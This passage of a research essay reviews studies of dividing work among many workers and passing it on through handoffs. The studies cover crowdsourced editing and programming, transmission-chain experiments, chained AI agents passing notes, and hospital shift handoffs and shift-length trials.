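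Their answer was a fixed workflow called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a paragraph, up to ten workers first read it and mark passages that could be shorter, and the software keeps any passage that at least 20% of them marked. Up to five workers then see the whole paragraph but can edit only one highlighted passage, and they also say whether it could be cut entirely. Up to five more workers flag rewrites that contain mistakes or change the meaning. A majority vote removes the bad rewrites, and workers who rewrote the passage may not vote.

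One worker finds a problem and another fixes it, although giving both jobs to one person would save some reading. A lazy worker with a free choice picks the easiest problem, so many workers would fix the same easy problems and nobody would fix the hard ones. When someone else has already chosen the passage, even a lazy worker has to deal with it. The split also lets the software identify which edits address the same problem, which would be hard to work out from ten separately edited copies of a paragraph. Verification is a separate job because workers seemed better at judging rewrites than at writing them.

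In a test on five texts, ranging from a blog post to dense technical prose, one pass cut the texts to 78–90% of their original length. Further passes cut the blog post to less than half its original length, and it was still readable. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average. Typical working times for the three stages added up to about two minutes, and waiting for people to accept the jobs took another 18.5 minutes.

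Those two minutes cover only one worker per stage. The jobs paid eight, five and four cents, so $1.41 paid for about 26 jobs. At around 40 seconds each, they took 17 minutes of labour to remove some 14 words from an 87-word paragraph. An editor might do the same in two or three minutes, which would mean a slowdown of roughly six to nine times. This is a guess, because Bernstein and colleagues compared the crowd with Word's grammar checker, not with one person on the same pay.

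Workers found 33 of the 49 errors in five texts and corrected 29 of them, while Word's grammar checker found 15. Workers often corrected the most obvious error in a passage and missed a smaller one beside it. They also missed an error in the abbreviation "GUI" because they didn't know what it meant. Proofreading cost $3.40 per paragraph, more than shortening, because these paragraphs had many more passages to fix.

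The voting worked much better for proofreading than for shortening. Of 62 suggested corrections, 28 were ungrammatical, yet the vote produced a correct replacement for 29 of the 33 errors found. Of 126 suggested cuts and rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters removed 19 of these, along with 15 grammatical ones, so about a fifth of the remaining suggestions were ungrammatical. One likely reason is that proofreading voters chose the best suggestion, so one good option was enough. Shortening voters had to catch every bad rewrite, because Soylent was designed to offer the writer as many lengths as possible.

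Voting on single passages also couldn't catch edits that clashed. One technical sentence described two things, each with a short name in brackets. A worker cut the bracketed name from one, and a different worker cut the description from the other, leaving only its name. Each edit was reasonable on its own, but together they made the sentence inconsistent. Both workers could read the whole paragraph, but neither knew what the other would cut. A final worker who read the assembled paragraph could have fixed the mismatch in seconds.

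Soylent also let people write their own instructions for the crowd. Workers understood the request and made an honest effort 88% of the time, but only about 71% of the results were free of mistakes. Two-part requests caused particular trouble. When someone asked for a picture and proof that its licence allowed reuse, some workers provided only the picture.

### Building on a stranger's answer

*Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) tested whether it helps to have workers continue someone else's unfinished work, which Find-Fix-Verify never asks them to do. In one arrangement, each worker saw what earlier workers had produced and tried to improve on it, as in a relay. In the other, the same number of workers each started from scratch. Ought's relay did not include this comparison.

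| Task | Workers per item | Relay | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing 30 images (rating out of 10) | 6 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Naming 6 invented companies (average rating out of 10) | 6 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Reading 12 blurred passages (words correct) | 16 | 65% | 62% |

The relay did better every time. Its lead was statistically significant for image descriptions and, once workers could see a long list of earlier suggestions, for company names. The lead on blurred text could easily be due to chance. Each image description cost 37 cents, made up of two cents for each of six writers and one cent for each of the 25 votes that picked the best version. In the relay, a vote followed every new attempt and the next writer received the winning version, so a bad attempt wasted only one turn. In Ought's relay, nothing stopped a bad line of code from reaching everyone who came later.

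Most of the writers used the description they received. About 31% added to the end of it, 27% reworked or expanded it, and 17% ignored it and started again. They spent about 211 seconds on average, the same as writers who started with an empty box, but the relay's final descriptions were longer, at 336 characters against 241. When Little and colleagues controlled for length, the difference in ratings disappeared. Writers in the relay had collected more facts about each picture, but there is no sign that the relay improved the writing in any other way. A description of at most 500 characters takes only seconds to read, so each writer needed very little time to catch up on the earlier work.

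Company names improved as the list of earlier suggestions grew, and the last workers in the relay averaged 6.7, clearly above the 6.2 of people working alone. But seeing other people's work had a drawback, since people working alone came up with the best name for four of the six companies. For a headphone shop, their best name was "music brain", rated 8.3, while the relay's best was "Easy on the Ears", at 7.3. For an online chat company, the first worker in the relay put "chat" in all five names, and so did the next two. Only three of the first 15 names from people working alone contained the word. Letting workers see each other's ideas suits a customer who wants a decent list of names, but keeping them apart is probably better for getting one excellent name.

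With blurred text, an early mistake could ruin the relay. One passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house." By the eighth worker, it had become a friendly invitation that began "Please do ask" and ended "anything you desire". Eight more workers filled in a few gaps and left the rest alone. The final version had 30% of the words right, although several people who started from scratch had read the passage almost perfectly. A worker on another passage complained that it was hard to see anything but the words already there.

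Workers in this experiment did not vote between turns, and each saw only the latest guess for every word. A vote might not have helped, since the wrong version made some sense and voters would have been looking at the same blurred text. Little and colleagues suggested running several relays side by side and continuing only the best one. That limits the damage from a bad start, but someone still has to recognise which relay is best. The AI agents in Engram could judge inherited designs more easily because they could measure what each one cost.

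Even the relay's small lead on blurred text may come from how Little and colleagues chose the final words. They took the most common guess for each word, which favours a relay because anyone who leaves a word alone counts as agreeing with it. If they had counted a word as correct whenever anyone guessed it, people working from scratch would have scored 76% and the relay 71%. Relay workers did spend less time, 130 seconds each against 159.

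### Smaller pieces for the same person

When a job goes to several strangers, the pieces get smaller and the people change at the same time. In 2015 Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, in *Break It Down*, separated the two by having one person do all the pieces. They recruited 110 people online, paid them $3 each, and assigned each person to one kind of task:

| Task | Whole | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
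| Arithmetic (42 people) | Add up ten prices on a receipt | Add one price at a time to a running total |
| Sorting (28 people) | Order seven lines by how many odd numbers each contains | Say which of two lines has more, again and again |
| Transcription (40 people) | Type out 30 seconds of an audiobook | Type out five short clips of it |

Everyone did the task four times, whole and in pieces, each with and without interruptions. The pieces took longer overall. For arithmetic, the paper reports a difference of about 42 seconds in its text, but 19 seconds on top of 55 in its statistical model, so working in pieces increased the time by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.8. Sorting also took significantly longer in pieces. This isn't surprising, because the software used a standard sorting method that needs about 13 comparisons for seven lines, so a person who counted again for every comparison would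 count about 26 lines instead of seven. Transcription took about as long either way, probably because people who had the whole clip kept pausing it and so were already working in pieces.

In return, people made fewer mistakes on all three tasks. For arithmetic, the model's estimated chance of a wrong total was about 10% with the whole receipt and 5% with one price at a time. People also found the pieces easier. On average, 77% preferred them, and scores on a standard questionnaire about mental workload were 6% to 9% lower.

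Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may have done better with small pieces because they wrote more down. Someone adding up a receipt in pieces has to write down a running total after every price, while someone with the whole receipt can try to keep it in their head. If this explains the improvement, small pieces aren't better in themselves, and telling people with the whole receipt to keep a written total might work just as well. Splitting forces everyone to use a careful method, so it should help most when they would otherwise have used a careless one. George and Stuhlmüller's results with language models fit this pattern, since ChatGPT checked claims better one at a time but the stronger GPT-4 hardly improved.

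The interruptions are like small handoffs, because the worker then has to resume the task from whatever is on the screen. A sum with two-digit numbers popped up eight times, about ten seconds apart, and blocked the task until the person solved it. Interruptions clearly slowed people who were adding up a whole receipt, even excluding the time spent on the sums. They made little difference to people working in pieces, who were never far from a stopping point. Across the three tasks, however, the evidence that working in pieces protects against interruption is weak, and interruptions had no clear effect on errors in either format.

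This experiment comes closest to testing piece size directly, but it leaves out much of what makes splitting difficult. The same person did every piece in one sitting, so nobody had to learn what another worker had done. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found that people did simple writing microtasks faster straight after another of the same type. A worker who does one piece and leaves never gets that benefit. Cheng and colleagues also chose tasks that were easy to split, and noted that many complex tasks have no obvious structure for dividing them.

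### Letting the crowd make the plan

In all these experiments, researchers decided how to divide the work. In 2011 a group at Carnegie Mellon University built a system called CrowdForge that let workers make part of that decision. To write an article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline with headings such as "History". For each heading, several others each found one fact, and another worker turned the facts into a paragraph. The software then joined the paragraphs without further editing. The researchers still fixed these three stages in advance, but they didn't have to know what the article would cover.

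They made five articles this way, at an average of $3.26 and 36 jobs each. They also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone, so the budgets were roughly equal in money but not in time. Raters gave the group's articles an average of 4.01 out of 5, the individuals' articles 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia entry 3.95. But the group's articles were also longer, averaging 658 words against 393, and in the image experiment length alone had explained why raters preferred the relay's descriptions. The individuals also had little reason to keep writing for a flat $3.05, so the difference in ratings may be due as much to how people were paid as to splitting the work.

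One of the five articles suffered from a bad outline. A single worker had written the outline, and later workers filled in its headings. To prevent this, the group tried having a worker combine three outlines into one, using only material from those three. When other workers compared 20 combined outlines with 20 originals, they chose the combined one 61% of the time. Seven of the originals won 35% of their comparisons or fewer, but none of the combined outlines did that badly. About 30 later jobs depend on the outline, so it is worth spending a little more on it.

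The group also had workers build a table comparing cars for a family, which took 54 jobs and cost $3.70. They couldn't get any worker to make such a table alone, even for more money. This mostly shows that people on Mechanical Turk don't want long jobs, so it isn't strong evidence for splitting.

Their hardest test was to turn a scientific paper on how social influence makes songs popular into a newspaper story. At first, workers got the paper and had to name the most important thing in it for a general reader, but this was too much for one job. They did better with only the abstract, plus an example consisting of another paper's abstract and the opening of a news story about that paper. The finished workflow had 31 subtasks, collected 262 contributions and cost about $100, not counting the time of the researchers and the two journalists who helped them design it. Expert raters scored the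 openings from 1.25 to 6.25 out of 7, and the descriptions of the research from 1.8 to 4.4. Nobody mentioned one of the main findings, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. Splitting the work may not be to blame, since the paper's author said that many professional reporters had missed it too.

Turkomatic, a system from 2012, gave the crowd more control over the plan. Workers could break a request into steps, and other workers could break those steps down further. Crowds that planned alone were only partly successful, but the results improved substantially when the person who had requested the work could watch the plan develop and correct it. That person knew what the work was for, which the workers doing the smallest steps had to guess from those steps.

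### A long article without an editor

CrowdForge needed an outline before anyone had read about the subject. In the Knowledge Accelerator, built by Nathan Hahn, Joseph Chang, Ji Eun Kim and Niki Kittur, workers first collected information from the web, and the outline came from what they found. Spice (2016), in *Big Thinking in Small Pieces*, the university's announcement of the system, describes how people and software shared the work. The workers judged messy sources such as car owners' forums, which software at the time understood poorly. A machine-learning program grouped their findings into topics, assigned new jobs accordingly and built up the article's structure, so no worker had to keep the whole article in mind.

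The researchers tried it on 11 questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain or repair a PlayStation 3 that shows a yellow light. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, including the top five Google results, except on travel questions. Kittur attributed this exception to the amount of commercial effort that goes into travel sites. The answers consist largely of separate tips, so a reader loses little if two sections don't refer to each other. A detective story or a legal argument would be a much harder test because its parts depend on one another.

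Each article cost about $100, roughly 30 times as much as CrowdForge's articles about New York. Kittur said the cost might fall substantially if a list were enough instead of a coherent article, which suggests that much of the money went on making the pieces fit together. The web pages also don't show what one person could have done with the same question and $100, which would have been the matched comparison.

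Other researchers asked crowd workers to combine several web pages into one outline. The workers were faster and did better work when they could see more of the material and the software imposed less structure. Soylent's workers, whose edits clashed, would also have benefited from a little more information about the other pieces. But if everyone sees everything, each worker has to spend time getting oriented, which microtasks are meant to avoid. Seeing other people's work can also mislead workers, as it did with the blurred text.

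By 2017 one of the main developers of these workflows had come to doubt how far they could go. Bernstein (2017) said in a talk that even teams of hired experts working this way could not do full software engineering or produce a film, though they could make quick prototypes and animate a short prompt. His group had not found a process structured enough for a computer to manage that still left people free to change the plan.

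## Software built by strangers in short sessions

Programs are harder to split than encyclopedia articles, because a wrong assumption in one part can stop another part from running. But a computer can immediately test whether a part works. *Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Towne and colleagues, 2014) describes CrowdCode, a system that relies on such tests. Strangers use it to write small JavaScript programs in jobs lasting a few minutes, and none of them sees the whole program. LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues tested an improved version in a later paper also called *Microtask Programming*.

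### One function or one test

A function is a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns an output. The client, whoever wants the program, describes the main functions and the kinds of data they use. For each function, CrowdCode then creates one job to start writing the code and another to list the cases that tests should cover.

Suppose the program has to apply the rules of checkers. A worker might get a function that decides whether a move is legal. She sees its description, the definitions of the data and any code earlier workers have written for it, but no other functions. She can write a few lines and leave the rest as notes in plain English for someone else to finish. If she needs a separate function, such as one that finds all of a player's pieces, she writes a one-line request for it. Another worker checks whether one already exists, and if not, the crowd describes, writes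 and tests a new one.

LaToza and colleagues argue that a fixed workflow like Find-Fix-Verify can't work for programming, because nobody knows which functions a program needs until people start writing it. CrowdCode therefore creates new jobs in response to what workers submit.

CrowdCode also lets workers find bugs without anyone reading the whole program. Finding bugs was a serious problem in Ought's relay. When a test fails, the worker can see what each of the other functions returned. If one value looks wrong, she types in the right one and runs the test again. CrowdCode turns her correction into a new test for the function that returned the wrong value, and someone else is assigned to fix that function.

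### When one change affects other people's work

CrowdCode lets only one person at a time work on a function or test, so two people can't overwrite each other's edits. But if a worker adds an input to a function, every other function that uses it has to supply that input. CrowdCode creates a job for each of these functions, and for each test, showing what has changed. In early versions, even rewording a function's description created these jobs. Workers often did this just to fix typos, which caused a lot of needless work, so the later version creates jobs only when a function's name or inputs change.

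Workers can also interpret the same description differently, since one person writes the code from it, another writes the tests, and neither knows how the other has read it. In the 2014 study, some descriptions gave the wrong type of data. Test writers had no way to report this, so they had to write tests with the same mistake. Workers using the later version could report faults, and they reported 63. Test writers reported 43 of these, mostly because the test case was badly described. For example, one test was supposed to check that an element was "well-formed", with no explanation of what that meant.

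### What the crowds produced

The table covers both CrowdCode studies and a related system described in *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues, 2019). Lines of code exclude tests.

| Program | Workers | Working hours | Jobs completed | Lines of code | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers rules | 12 | 14.25 | 265 | 480 | 34 |
| Drawing program (built twice) | 14 | 44 | 1,008 | 490 | 11 |
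| To-do list | 9 | 21 | 350 | 216 | 10 |

The last two rows count only time spent on jobs that workers submitted. Including tutorials, surveys, waiting and abandoned jobs, the totals were 70 hours and 31.5 hours.

In the checkers study, writing part of a function took 5.4 minutes on average and writing a test took 2.8. The group did not finish the program, but 11 of the 12 participants thought they would be more likely to contribute to an open-source project if it worked this way.

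Groups of six and eight people each worked on the drawing program for five hours. CrowdCode discarded any job that took longer than ten minutes, and a worker could add at most ten statements of code per job. People submitted their first job after about 14.5 minutes on average, and the median time was under five minutes for every kind of job. The median was about five and a half minutes the first time a worker tried a kind of job, compared with a minute and a half otherwise. Learning a new kind of job therefore took around four minutes, not counting anything the worker had to learn about the program itself.

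Neither group finished. The researchers then repaired the code until it passed tests the workers had never seen. They had to change or add 13 lines in one group's program and 102 in the other's, equal to 37% of the code that group had written.

Reviewing other people's work took 37% of the working time, while writing functions took 17%. The two groups also wrote 2,920 lines of tests, about six times as many as in the program. Reviewers rated the people who listed test cases on how thorough they were, but other workers had to write the tests. The checkers group had no reviews, which is probably one reason it wrote code so much faster. Nobody measured how well its code worked.

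None of these studies timed one programmer writing the same program alone, so they don't show how much splitting the work slows it down. LaToza and colleagues accept that short jobs make each hour of work less productive. They hope to attract people who have only ten minutes to spare and would otherwise contribute nothing, because joining an open-source project normally takes days or weeks.

### Keeping the test and the code together

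Aghayi and colleagues changed how they divided the work so that one person handles a single behaviour from start to finish, such as rejecting a date in the wrong format. She picks it out of the function's description, writes a test for it, writes the code and fixes any bugs. The test and the code then come from the same reading of the description, so a misunderstanding can end up in both, and only a reviewer might notice it.

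These larger jobs still took a median of about four minutes, with a limit of 15, though people needed 24 minutes on average to submit their first one. They wrote less than twice as much test code as program code, a big improvement on the drawing groups, but produced program code at about the same rate. The finished to-do list passed 27 of the researchers' 34 tests. The researchers found four defects in all, and one of them, a missing condition, caused four of the seven failures.

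In pilot studies, Aghayi and colleagues rejected code that contained errors. People spent the full 15 minutes trying to fix everything and lost their work when time ran out. In the main study, they could hand over broken code along with any feedback from the reviewer. Reviewers accepted a smaller share of the work in the second session than in the first, possibly because people had done the easy behaviours first. A crowd's early progress may therefore be a poor guide to how long the whole job will take.

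The researchers, acting as the client, had also done most of the design. They specified 12 functions and their data, and the crowd added only one more.

### Specialists with hours instead of minutes

Also in 2014, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues gave each worker a larger piece of the work in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*. They hired designers, usability researchers and web developers through a freelance marketplace. A program called Foundry showed each person their task and notified the next person when to start. To turn a rough sketch into a working web app, a designer draws the screens, a usability researcher criticises them and the designer revises them. A developer then builds the app, the researcher tests it with users, and the developer fixes the problems they had.

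In the experiment, six teams with 22 people in total built a small app for planning a party. All six had Foundry's chat and shared folder, but only three had the step-by-step plan and automatic handoffs. The other three saw one long task and had to organise themselves.

Teams with the plan worked a combined 13 hours and 2 minutes on average, compared with 23 hours and 47 minutes for the self-organised teams. All six apps were good enough. Designers on the self-organised teams spent more than twice as long as those with a plan, partly because people invented work while they waited for someone else to finish. But one self-organised team delivered its app faster than any other team, in 12 hours and 24 minutes of elapsed time. Its members all worked at once, for a total of 29 hours and 20 minutes.

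Every team with a plan used less labour than every team without one, though the closest two were only 17 minutes apart. This is the clearest result possible with three teams on each side, and chance alone would produce it one time in 20. The labour totals leave out the researchers' own work designing the plan and using it on three earlier apps. Retelny and colleagues said future studies should include teams with a human project manager, which might have done just as well.

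The planned teams coped better when someone left, because they could quickly hire a replacement for a defined task. When a developer left one of the self-organised teams, the new developer had to start from scratch because the other members had also disappeared by then.

### Plans that workers can change

The same research group later found these plans too rigid. While preparing the study reported in *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017), the group tried flash teams on more open-ended projects, and the teams kept failing because nobody could break the goal down completely in advance. The group also published *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that year.

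The argument against fixed workflows is that people on a complex project find out what is needed by building part of it. One of the projects in the 2017 study was an app for ambulance crews to report injuries to a hospital before they arrive. User tests of an early version showed that the design had to change to handle the most serious injuries, and the team leaders proposed 15 new tasks that no planner had foreseen. CrowdCode can add jobs as it goes, but only for events its designers expected, such as a failed test, and it can't detect that the client has asked for the wrong program.

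Valentine and colleagues responded by making the plan editable. Any worker could copy it, change the tasks or roles, and send the new version to the person one level up for approval, much as programmers propose changes to shared code. Three organisations worked this way for six weeks, with 93 hired workers completing 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. They produced the ambulance app, a storytelling card game with its own app, and a website for planning workshops at the consulting firm Accenture. They made 566 changes to their plans, about two-thirds of them from team leaders and 22% from ordinary members. Outside experts judged all three products acceptable.

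Valentine and colleagues only set out to show that such projects were possible, so the study had no comparison teams. Without them, it can't separate the benefit of an editable plan from the benefit of a leader who stays throughout and has money to spend. The three projects cost about $89,000 in total. Some workers wanted more careful planning and fewer changes, and people fixing small bugs found it easier to coordinate directly than to update the plan.

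The workers also had far more time than those in the microtask studies, averaging 35 hours each. Automatic hiring took about 14 minutes, so the leaders could have hired someone new for every task, but they often rehired people who had already worked on the project. This reduced the time spent getting newcomers started.

### What a maintainer already knows

Valentine and colleagues expected their approach to suit some work badly, such as projects that depend on years of familiarity with a huge code base. METR measured how much such familiarity can matter in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), using a small set of issues from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the maintainers who look after that code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the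 maintainers' times would predict.

This is a serious problem for any scheme that keeps replacing its workers. If a maintainer can fix an issue in 20 minutes, a contractor would need between 100 minutes and six hours at METR's ratios. If most of the difference is time spent learning the code, a newcomer with ten minutes would run out of time before starting the fix. A contractor who stays can use what she has learned on the next issue, but in a relay each new worker has to relearn much of the code unless the notes explain it. The comparison doesn't show how much time good notes could save.

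It is also a small sample from one organisation, and the range from 5 to 18 is wide. The maintainers may have been faster programmers, or have known what a colleague meant by a vaguely worded issue. Skill alone probably doesn't explain even a factor of 5, since the usual spread between people in METR's timings is about 2.3. Kwa and colleagues show that prior knowledge can matter a great deal. But the ratio could be much lower in a project with well-documented code and parts that are easy to understand separately, so their figures shouldn't be used as a general multiplier.

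CrowdCode's newcomers were contributing within about 15 minutes, but they were writing small new programs from descriptions that the researchers had prepared, so there was little history to learn. None of the microtask studies asked strangers to repair a large existing program.

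## Laboratory chains and hospital shifts

Psychologists who study how knowledge builds up over generations have also run relays, which they call transmission chains. They control what each person passes to the next so that they can compare kinds of handoff, which Ought did not do. Hospitals have tested handoffs on a much larger scale, because doctors have to leave their patients with someone else when their shifts end.

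### Two lives per game

The laboratory experiment most like Ought's relay used video games. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues had 80 people play ten unfamiliar games in ten chains of eight. Each person played each game with two lives, then edited the message they had inherited and passed it on. A typical session lasted 47 to 57 minutes, or about five minutes per game, including the reading and writing.

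The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each generation added about 1.5 more. In most games, the chains got as far as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives. Measured in lives, slowdown was therefore close to 1. That measure leaves out the time people spent on messages, and the lone players came from an earlier experiment with different pay. But every new player in a chain had to start from the first level, while the lone players could resume where they had died.

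Players earned a bonus if the next person did well, so they had a reason to write helpful messages. The text box already contained the old message, so a weak player who changed nothing still passed on any good advice in it. In some chains, one player beat a whole game, the next failed the first level, and the one after that beat the whole game again. Length alone did not make a message better. The next player benefited most from specific statements about how the game worked or what to do.

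Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, adapted this design for language models, and the models' chains did worse. Liu built 56 small text worlds, each with hidden rules that could be written in 300 characters. One agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the chain, eight agents played one life each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. With all six models, the chain learned less than the lone agent. Its eighth agent did about as well as the lone agent did after 2.5 to 4.1 lives, so the chain learned roughly two to three times more slowly.

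Liu then varied the handoff. These are the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where its chain lost the most, averaged over the last four lives:

| What each new agent received | What the note's writer had read | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 1,500-character note | The previous note and one life | 3.83 |
| A 300-character note | The records of all lives so far | 3.47 |
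| The records of all earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| One agent played all eight lives | No note | 4.24 |

A newcomer with the full records did as well as the agent that had played every life, so changing the worker did no harm. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Some rules become clear only after several lives, and a writer who has seen one life doesn't know which observations will matter later. Asking for a different kind of note made little difference. Going back to the records helped a lot but gave the writer more to read after every turn. The loss was much smaller on most worlds. Across all 56, the ordinary chain scored 3.77 and the lone agent 4.41.

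### A faster wheel that nobody understood

A chain of people can also improve something without any of them knowing why it works. In a 2019 experiment in Lille, 14 chains of five students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that students could put in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 arrangements. Each student had five tries, and the next student saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

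The average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so four handoffs closed roughly 70% of the gap. After their tries, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5. Guessing would give 3.3, because there were three possible answers, including "no difference".

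This handoff takes almost no time to read. A student can start from the better of the two inherited wheels, move a weight and see whether the speed goes up, but this only works if every attempt gets a score. The researchers did not ask anyone to make all 25 tries alone, so the experiment does not measure any slowdown from splitting the work.

In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without theories. The wheel is faster when its weights are close to the hub, which lets it spin up more easily, and when there is extra weight towards the top right, which gives it a better start. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about the hub, 17 got one about the top right, and six got one that covered both. The other 18 got irrelevant theories.

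Students who inherited the hub theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on test questions about the factor their theory covered and worse on those about the other factor, and students with the top-right theory showed the opposite pattern. Students without a theory tried a wider range of wheels. With only two factors, the gain and the loss cancelled out, but the researchers expect narrow theories to do more harm when many factors matter. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a similar problem in a computer model of social learning, tested in a version of Tessler's experiment. When a game had more than one winning strategy, a message could describe only one, and performance sometimes dropped because later players did not explore the others.

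Explanations may still be useful. Most of the students' theories were wrong or incomplete, and a good one might have helped more, as a good explanation did for Engram's agents. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, argued in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that the students had some understanding, though imperfect, since they did not move the weights at random.

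### Choosing whom to copy

A good method can die out because it is hard to teach. For *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues gave 3,450 people a sorting puzzle. Each person saw six pictures with a hidden order and compared two at a time. A pair in the wrong order swapped places, and people scored higher the fewer comparisons they needed. The participants formed 20 populations of 12 generations each. From the second generation on, everyone could learn from the previous generation's demonstrations and written descriptions. In ten populations, they saw those people's scores and chose whom to learn from. In the other ten, the scores were hidden.

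People in the first generation, who worked alone, averaged 0.33 out of 1. Later generations averaged 0.40 with hidden scores and 0.49 with visible ones. Thompson and colleagues also had some people work alone for 52 tries, as many as four generations would get. These people scored higher than the populations with hidden scores, where each person inherited a method from a random predecessor, but lower than those with visible scores.

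Most people whose method the researchers could identify used either selection sort or gnome sort. Selection sort compares the first picture with each of the others, then the second with each of those left, and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons and is easy to explain. Gnome sort works through neighbouring pairs, and each next step depends on whether the last pair swapped. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but it is harder to describe and remember. By the last few generations, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations with hidden scores, while gnome sort dominated eight of the ten in which people could choose. Even so, 65% of people who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers.

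Demonstrations preserved the complex methods better than written descriptions did, which is a reason to hand over an example of the work along with a note. However, choosing between people takes more labour. Each generation had 15 members, so a population used as much labour as 15 relays. In a relay with one worker per turn there is nobody to choose between, but the next worker can still receive the best version so far, as the writers of image descriptions did in Little and colleagues' experiment. Without any selection, good methods can also fade quickly. When another group of researchers put an algorithm into chains of human players, the people immediately after it did better, but the gain soon disappeared further down the chain.

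### Verdicts without the evidence

In *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022) let people pass on much less. Their 600 participants decided which of eight made-up labels applied to a cartoon gemstone. They worked in three networks, each with ten generations of 20 people, and usually finished in under ten minutes. For each label, a participant saw four test results, which came out positive 60% of the time if the label applied and 30% if it didn't. Participants also saw the verdicts of a random person from the previous generation and could ask to see someone else's, but they never saw the test results behind them.

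Four results are weak evidence. If a label is true and someone starts with even odds on it, four results typically raise the odds to only about two to one. The 40 results from all ten generations would typically raise them to more than 2,000 to one. Hardy and colleagues proved that an infinitely large population could use all of this evidence without anyone seeing more than their own four results. Each person picks a random predecessor and is more likely to accept that person's verdict if it fits their own results. Anyone who rejects a verdict picks another predecessor. The share of people who hold a belief then equals its probability given all the evidence so far, so the population doesn't need a written record.

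Real participants managed this only in part. The share of people who chose a label correlated at 0.60 with all the evidence so far, but at 0.88 with the four newest results. Some old information survived, but people relied mainly on what they had just seen. In a second experiment, 1,000 people designed spaceships from good and bad parts. The correlation with all the evidence was 0.65 when each generation had 20 people, who made four test flights each and got clear results. It fell to 0.16 when each generation had five people, who made one flight each and got noisier results.

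Passing on only a verdict is a poor handoff because the next person can't tell a "yes" based on one lucky result from a "yes" based on forty results. In the gemstone task, each person could have passed on a running count of positive results, and nothing would have been lost. But this requires knowing in advance what to count, which Liu's agents did not know.

### A standard handoff for hospital patients

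In hospitals, residents (doctors in training) hand over their patients at the end of a shift. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) describes what happened when children's units at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada adopted a standard handoff format called I-PASS. The departing resident gives the severity of the illness, a summary of the case, a to-do list and a plan for what might go wrong. The resident taking over then repeats back the main points. The hospitals also gave residents several hours of training, and senior doctors watched handoffs and gave feedback.

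Across the study's 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Residents communicated more of the important information, yet spoken handoffs took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4. The to-do list supplies the clear next step that Ought's relay notes often lacked.

The study compared six months at each hospital before the change with the same six months a year or so later, without randomisation, so other things may have improved in between. The nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in, though the doctors who classified the incidents did not. Injuries that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. But errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals, even though handoffs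 improved there too. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that handoffs stayed better for 18 months but that readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. A better note may have little effect on outcomes that depend mostly on the operation.

### Shorter shifts and more patients

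Hospitals have also tested how long each doctor should work. Shorter shifts should leave doctors less tired, but they also mean more handoffs. An early randomised trial compared a schedule with frequent shifts of at least 24 hours to one with shifts of at most 16 hours. Residents made 36% more serious errors on the schedule with longer shifts. In 2011 the body that accredits US training programs limited first-year residents to 16-hour shifts.

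Two large trials then randomly assigned programs to keep such limits or to allow longer shifts. FIRST, in surgery, found no difference in deaths or serious complications, and iCOMPARE, in internal medicine, found no difference in deaths. The limit ended in 2017, after the FIRST results. *Formal guidelines from an expert panel* reports that a trial of 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules in intensive care also found no difference in harm to patients.

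These results could mean that shift length matters little, or that the benefit of rest and the harm from extra handoffs cancel out. Neither FIRST nor iCOMPARE specified how hospitals should shorten the shifts. A sleep study covered in the review *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* suggests that the iCOMPARE residents with shorter shifts were not better rested.

A third trial, ROSTERS, collected more detail by having observers follow residents around the clock. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, studied six children's intensive care units. Each unit used both schedules for eight months, in random order.

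| | With shifts of 24 hours or more | With shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Working hours per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours of sleep per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |

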